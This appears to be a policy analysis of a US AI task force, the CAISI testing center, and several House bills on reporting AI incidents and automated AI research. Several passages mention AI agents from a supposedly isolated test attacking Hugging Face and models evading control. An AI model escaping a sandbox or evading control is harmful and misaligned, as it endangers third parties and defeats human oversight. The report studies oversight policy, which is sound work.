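The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in AI, and its review covers incident reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a more modest review of existing reporting mechanisms and of how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The modest version would be quicker to act on, since a new legal duty would need Congress. Neither version is known to cover routine figures on how much of its research a company has automated.

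The task force began making demands before it issued its recommendations. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

At its first meeting, in the week of October 12, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the study's three subjects. CAISI was about to publish guidance on that subject, but the council will write the study, though it could still ask CAISI for help. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that Sacks co-chairs the council. Sacks is a technology investor who in July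 called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competitors. He also takes part in the task force as an outside participant.

Like CAISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is missing from the White House AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Some task force members can get the president's attention, and the group will need technical advice. CAISI could become important by supplying it, whoever formally leads the center.

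A company would have trouble telling where a report to the task force might end up. The charter allows the task force's work to be extended or transferred elsewhere after the 120 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. An office that promised in November to keep a report secret might have given its files to another office by spring.

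The task force has also taken charge of the White House accord that six companies signed in September. On December 3, its members met the companies and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for stopping its models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The task force's own report is due at about the same time, when it will have seen the companies' plans but few finished audits.

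The White House's summary of the meeting, as Reuters reported it, includes no role for CAISI in checking any of this. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up their own evaluators and hiring outside ones. One answer is that a company can switch to an outside evaluator that asks easier questions, but there is only one CAISI. While cooperation is voluntary, though, a company can still limit CAISI's access or stop working with it, as it can with an outside evaluator.

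### Would a closer relationship make CAISI stronger?

AP reports that some people think bringing CAISI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The best evidence that it could gain prominence comes from Britain. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has, although it also lacks regulatory powers. These ties haven't kept the institute's findings hidden, since OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with discovering vulnerabilities in their models. CAISI, by contrast, has been publishing less while moving closer to political leaders.

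The hope of more money is a weaker reason for the move. The administration had already asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget before anyone reported the plan to move its officials, so the center didn't need to be in the White House to get that request. Congress would still have to provide the money, and the unexplained halt in publication won't have helped persuade it.

Critics fear that the White House could alter CAISI's findings or mute them to please the technology industry. Alteration seems less likely because CAISI's testers would know if an official changed a result, and so might the company whose model they had tested. Muting is much easier because an official can leave a finding out of a summary without lying. The June halt is arguably an example of muting.

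For instance, CAISI might conclude that one company's research had doubled in speed and that its staff could no longer review most of what its AI agents did. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and has rejected calls for a pause in AI development. Someone writing him a one-page summary could put the doubling at the top, as good news about competition with China, and leave the lack of review for an appendix, without writing anything inaccurate.

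A company has a different fear, that officials will use its report against it. There is no public evidence that officials have done this with anything a company told CAISI. But the task force's leaders include the head of the FTC, which investigates companies, and a senior official of the department that blacklisted Anthropic. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Secrecy would help protect a company's plans from its competitors, but it would also make it harder for the company to find out who in the government had read them, and why.

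A company that takes this fear seriously should send CAISI only what it could tolerate a hostile official reading, such as a few defined figures and accounts of incidents whose causes it has already fixed. It could show more sensitive material to CAISI's staff on the company's premises. It should also publish a short summary of its main conclusions to point to if an official later misrepresents them. But CAISI would then get little of the evidence on what is driving the company's progress, which it would most need to judge whether research is speeding up.

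A company that expects CAISI to gain influence has reasons to disclose more. If it wants the government to slow down the whole industry, its confidential warning has to reach someone who can act. And if officials are considering controls on its models, a CAISI that already has accurate information can correct a rumor the same day. But that influence would make other companies more guarded, especially if CAISI's findings could lead to export controls.

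A company on good terms with the administration could report candidly at little risk, but one in a dispute with it, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, would have good reason to withhold information. If reporting stayed voluntary, the government might learn most about the companies it already trusted. A legal duty to report would correct that imbalance, but it would also require some companies to give their secrets to officials they had reason to fear. CAISI could make misuse harder by recording who had read each report and telling the company. It could also send its conclusions to the White House and the relevant congressional committees on the same day, so that neither could quietly shelve them.

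## What would the bills before Congress change?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills under which AI developers would report on their internal research. Two of the three most relevant bills carry fines and would send the reports to the Commerce Department, but they don't mention CAISI. The third would give CAISI research figures, but only from companies that agree to have their models tested. The table lists what each bill would require.

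| Bill and type of report | Who reports | What | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new under secretary of commerce | Only staff who need to know; no FOIA exemption | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, internal use | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the under secretary agrees to another schedule | The under secretary | Only staff who need to know; no FOIA exemption | $1 million a day |
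| FRONTIER Act, outside assessments | Licensed auditors of developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer controls its risks adequately | At least every six months | The under secretary and the developer | FOIA exemption; the developer publishes a redacted copy | $1 million a day for an uncooperative developer |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the commerce secretary designates | Dangerous behavior and capabilities, including automated AI research | Seven days | The commerce secretary | FOIA exemption and limits on use against the company | $2 million a day |
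| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers that sign a testing memorandum with NIST | How much of the research behind the tested model AI did | On request | The director of NIST | No clause | None |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not name CAISI. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this official would receive the incident reports, write the rules and license the auditors. CAISI's staff could read a report only if the under secretary decided they had a specific need to.

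The quarterly summaries are the closest thing in the bill to an internal research report, and they resemble what California already collects. But a company would only have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk. As in California, this means the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A company could honestly conclude that its internal models pose little such risk, and never mention that they now run most of its experiments.

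The under secretary would have few ways to find out more. The bill allows rules on the format of the summaries, and an ambitious official might use these to ask every company for the same automation figures, but a company could object that this goes beyond format and changes the content. The under secretary would have no power to subpoena records or make a company answer questions about its summary. The bill bans false statements in the public report that accompanies a new model but not in the confidential summary, so a company that lied in the summary would have to be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements.

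The FRONTIER Act's incident rule is stronger than California's, under which loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Under the bill, it would count even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the term would very likely cover the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents from a supposedly isolated test. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably behind the attack, so its report would have been due on July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

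The bill is weak on secrecy. It tells the under secretary to protect incident reports and quarterly summaries from unauthorized access but doesn't exempt them from FOIA, so a company would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for confidential business information. The bill does exempt the auditors' reports, but that clause doesn't cite exemption 3 of FOIA, as Congress has required new secrecy laws to do since 2009. A court might overlook the omission because the intention is so plain, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt by adding the citation.

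State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the incident reports, the quarterly summaries and the auditors' assessments. This would help with enforcement, because they could sue a developer that didn't report even if the US attorney general did nothing. It would also put copies of a company's confidential summary in as many as fifty more offices, each subject to its own state's public-records law. Congress would get much less, because the under secretary's annual report to it would anonymize and aggregate the information about incidents, and the bill doesn't require that report to cover the quarterly summaries.

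### Licensed auditors

The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed by the under secretary. The auditor would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, whereas METR had such access at Anthropic only by invitation. The auditor's assessment would explicitly cover internal use. The auditor would have to tell the under secretary about any limits the company placed on its access, and the under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a significant change in risk.

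To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and measures it would use. It could lose the license if its independence was compromised, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. But the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The standard is also loose, since an auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could disagree about that.

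If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An emergency order could last up to 45 days at first, and then 90 days at a time. Defying it could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary would have to send each order to the relevant committees of Congress within three days. The bill would create a route from a technical finding to someone with the power to act on it, and CAISI currently has no such route.

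The new office might struggle to do any of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary, with no budget or special hiring authority. The fees developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules and set up secure ways to file reports. The office would probably have to borrow CAISI's staff, who are the department's main experts in testing models. CAISI could end up analyzing the reports without any legal claim to them.

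### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, though the bill's text is dated June 23. The commerce secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers. The bill is not limited to released models, so it could cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

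Despite its name, the bill covers some capabilities as well as incidents. A company would have to report evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development, but only if the model did so "when unprompted" and the company knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

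The second condition is fairly easy to meet because of the word "could". A company whose research had doubled in speed would have trouble denying that this might matter to national security. The word "unprompted" is a bigger obstacle. On the scale Anthropic uses, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt. Read literally, the bill would therefore exclude the 26% of research that Claude leads, and AI could lead all of a company's research without the company having to report anything. The sponsors probably meant to exclude only results that testers had deliberately coaxed out of a model. The secretary could say so in the guidelines the bill requires, or use a separate clause to add other reportable capabilities.

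The bill is otherwise well designed to get candid reports. It cites exemption 3 of FOIA and overrides state public-records laws. Officials couldn't use a report to regulate the company or to punish it for anything except breaking the reporting rules, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the company in court. The company would still be liable for what it had done if someone proved it from other evidence. These protections would still apply if the secretary shared a report with another agency, which would largely solve the problem of a report to CAISI ending up at the FTC.

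An exception allows action against risks to national security or public safety, which is sensible because officials shouldn't have to ignore a warning just because it came in a report. But the administration cited national security when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, so a company couldn't rule out that its report would lead to export controls.

The commerce secretary could also subpoena documents and witnesses to check whether a company had complied. An official who suspected that a company had automated its research without reporting it could therefore investigate. Neither CAISI nor the FRONTIER Act's under secretary could investigate in the same way. CAISI would get the reports only if the secretary assigned them to it, which would take only an instruction within the department.

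The secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Other reports would have a 30-day deadline, but as written it applies only to follow-up reports, apparently because of a drafting error. So a first report about automated research that posed no immediate danger might not have to go to Congress at all.

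### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) on August 29. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the announcement from Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

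The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is the only one of the three bills that is mainly about AI R&D automation. It would bar NIST's director from signing a memorandum for pre-deployment evaluation unless the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI had done. NIST could ask, for example, for any metric the company already keeps, an estimate of how much AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test how well the model could do AI research on its own.

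The text gives these tasks to NIST's director, but the sponsors expect CAISI to carry them out. Enactment would partly fill the gap in CAISI's mandate, because Congress would be telling NIST for the first time to assess trends in automated research. A later commerce secretary couldn't remove that duty by rewriting CAISI's task list.

Harrigan's office says participation would remain voluntary and companies would face no new mandates, MeriTalk reports. That is accurate but slightly understates the effect, because NIST couldn't sign a testing memorandum with a company that refused the new clause. The company would have to choose between disclosing its figures and losing that form of cooperation. Most developers would probably accept the clause to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, but if one refused, CAISI could lose its tests of that company's models as well as the research figures.

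The bill also has two gaps. It restricts what NIST may *enter into*, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing memoranda would probably stay as they are until renegotiated. It also applies only to memoranda of understanding. NIST calls the three newer arrangements "agreements", and if they have a different legal form, the clause might not cover the agreements that replace them. Replacing "memorandum of understanding" with "agreement" and setting a date for updating existing agreements would close both gaps.

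There is no secrecy clause, so the figures would have the same protection as anything else a company volunteers to CAISI. There is also no penalty for a wrong answer, though CAISI could at least compare the answer with its own tests.

### The draft that would have put CAISI in charge

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required developers to report accidents to CAISI and had CAISI license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Violations would have cost up to $1 million each. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, making it the only proposal to combine a legal duty to report to the center with a serious budget.

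The draft would also have written CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that part to another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, and notes that the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Published accounts place the center in the Commerce Department but leave unclear whether it would have stayed inside NIST. A director appointed by the secretary would have been less dependent on NIST's management but no more independent of the White House, since the secretary works for the president.

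Obernolte's more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI more money and hiring powers, which would help it read reports that companies volunteered or another office passed on. Requiring companies to file those reports would take a separate law.

Two other texts refer to AI incident reporting but would give CAISI little information. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which came less than two weeks before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.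 A company that automated its research with a model it kept to itself would not have to report incidents involving that model.

The other is the annual defense bill. Congress nearly always passes one, so sponsors often try to attach their proposals to it. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes its program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but the program covers the Defense Department's own systems. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a version that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. By December 1, lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,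 2026). It lists four bills that might supply the wording, none of which is one of the three reporting bills.

### A company that automates its research without an incident

Suppose all three main bills are in force, and a very large developer finishes a new model in January and uses it only internally. By March, agents running on the model choose, carry out and interpret 70% of the company's experiments. Engineers set a broad goal every Monday and read a summary every Friday. No loss of control occurs. The company plans to release a successor in October and has signed a new testing memorandum with NIST.

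The Institute for Progress cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. It also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has no incident to report, but its next quarterly summary is due by the spring. If the company's own risk framework treats automated research as a warning sign, as Anthropic's does, the summary will probably discuss it. Otherwise, the company can write that it has found no material risk of a catastrophe and leave out the 70%.

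The company's auditor is more likely to notice that people see most of the work only in a weekly summary. It has access to the company's records and could hardly assess the company's monitoring of its models without learning this. Its next report to the under secretary would be due within six months of the last. If the under secretary asked CAISI for help, CAISI would find out too.

However, this route would be slow to set up. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, the first auditor could get a license in about September. Developers would then have another year before they had to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until early 2029. If the industry's forecasts are right, the research could already be fully automated by then.

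Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the company might have to report within a week of noticing what its model could do. But its lawyers would point to the Monday goals and argue that the model had been prompted. If the secretary's guidelines had ruled out that argument, the company would have to report in March. It would then have to send updates as it learned more, but not a new figure every quarter. The report would go to the secretary, who could decide whether and when to pass it to CAISI.

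Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, CAISI would learn nothing until it tested the successor, perhaps in September. It could then ask how much of the research behind the successor was done by AI, and the company would have to disclose the 70% figure. Of the three bills, only this one would give CAISI the figure by design, though six months late and only if CAISI asked. If the company canceled the October release and kept the successor for its own research too, there would be no pre-deployment evaluation, and CAISI might never find out.

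The last possibility is the most worrying, because a company whose internal models were speeding up its research might well prefer to keep the best ones to itself. A small amendment would deal with this by requiring the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries to include the figures listed in the Whitesides bill, and requiring the under secretary to give CAISI a copy. CAISI would then receive the 70% figure in the spring, whether or not the company planned to release anything. Adding the secrecy clause from Moran's bill would make companies less reluctant to explain the figure.

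### What do developers and critics want?

No frontier developer appears to have taken a public position on whether CAISI, rather than another office, should receive these reports. OpenAI wants CAISI to have more money and support, but a company can want a stronger testing partner without wanting to be legally required to send it research figures. Under Anthropic's proposed bill, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department, which is compatible with a role for CAISI. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include chief executives and chief scientists, doesn't name an office to receive reports.

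Some in the industry objected to the June draft. One critic quoted by the Washington Examiner complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and the data developers would have to share. This looks like an objection to the duties themselves, which would apply equally if a new under secretary enforced them, so replacing CAISI in the FRONTIER Act did little to answer it.

The LessWrong post addresses the choice of office most directly. Its author doesn't expect CAISI to work particularly well in the near future, but doubts that an unfunded new office in the same department would be better. The post also lists Paul Christiano among the center's recent departures. If this is right, it weakens the case for relying on CAISI as it is now, but the under secretary would start with no staff.

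*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more favorable to the bill. It highlights the emergency powers, which CAISI has never had. Those powers are a decent argument for giving the final decision to a senior official, but CAISI could still read the reports first.

Most of the public dispute has been about state laws. The June draft would have blocked many of them for three years, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would limit states more narrowly, by stopping them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside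 audits and incident reporting.

If a federal law replaced California's quarterly summaries with reports to an office that had no staff, companies could have a stronger legal duty to report while fewer people read what they sent. The industry reasonably wants a single set of rules, since filing the same information with several governments wastes time. But a federal office should be ready to read the reports before Congress stops the states from collecting them.

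### What happens in January?

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends, but the act would do nothing for CAISI.

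The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report that Whitesides, Moran and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer will chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. The sponsors of two of the three main bills will be working together. The president can still veto any bill Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

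Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't signed on to her changes by the end of November. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those requirements could apply to the company with the 70% figure, depending on how much human involvement counts as "little".

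Trahan published a summary of the changes on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the bill would now survive, so California could keep collecting its own summaries. Neither Trahan's summary nor the article mentions a change in who would receive the federal reports, and the full text wasn't out by November 29. If the under secretary remains the recipient, CAISI's best chance of a formal role is a clause requiring the under secretary to send it the technical material, along with the money to analyze it.
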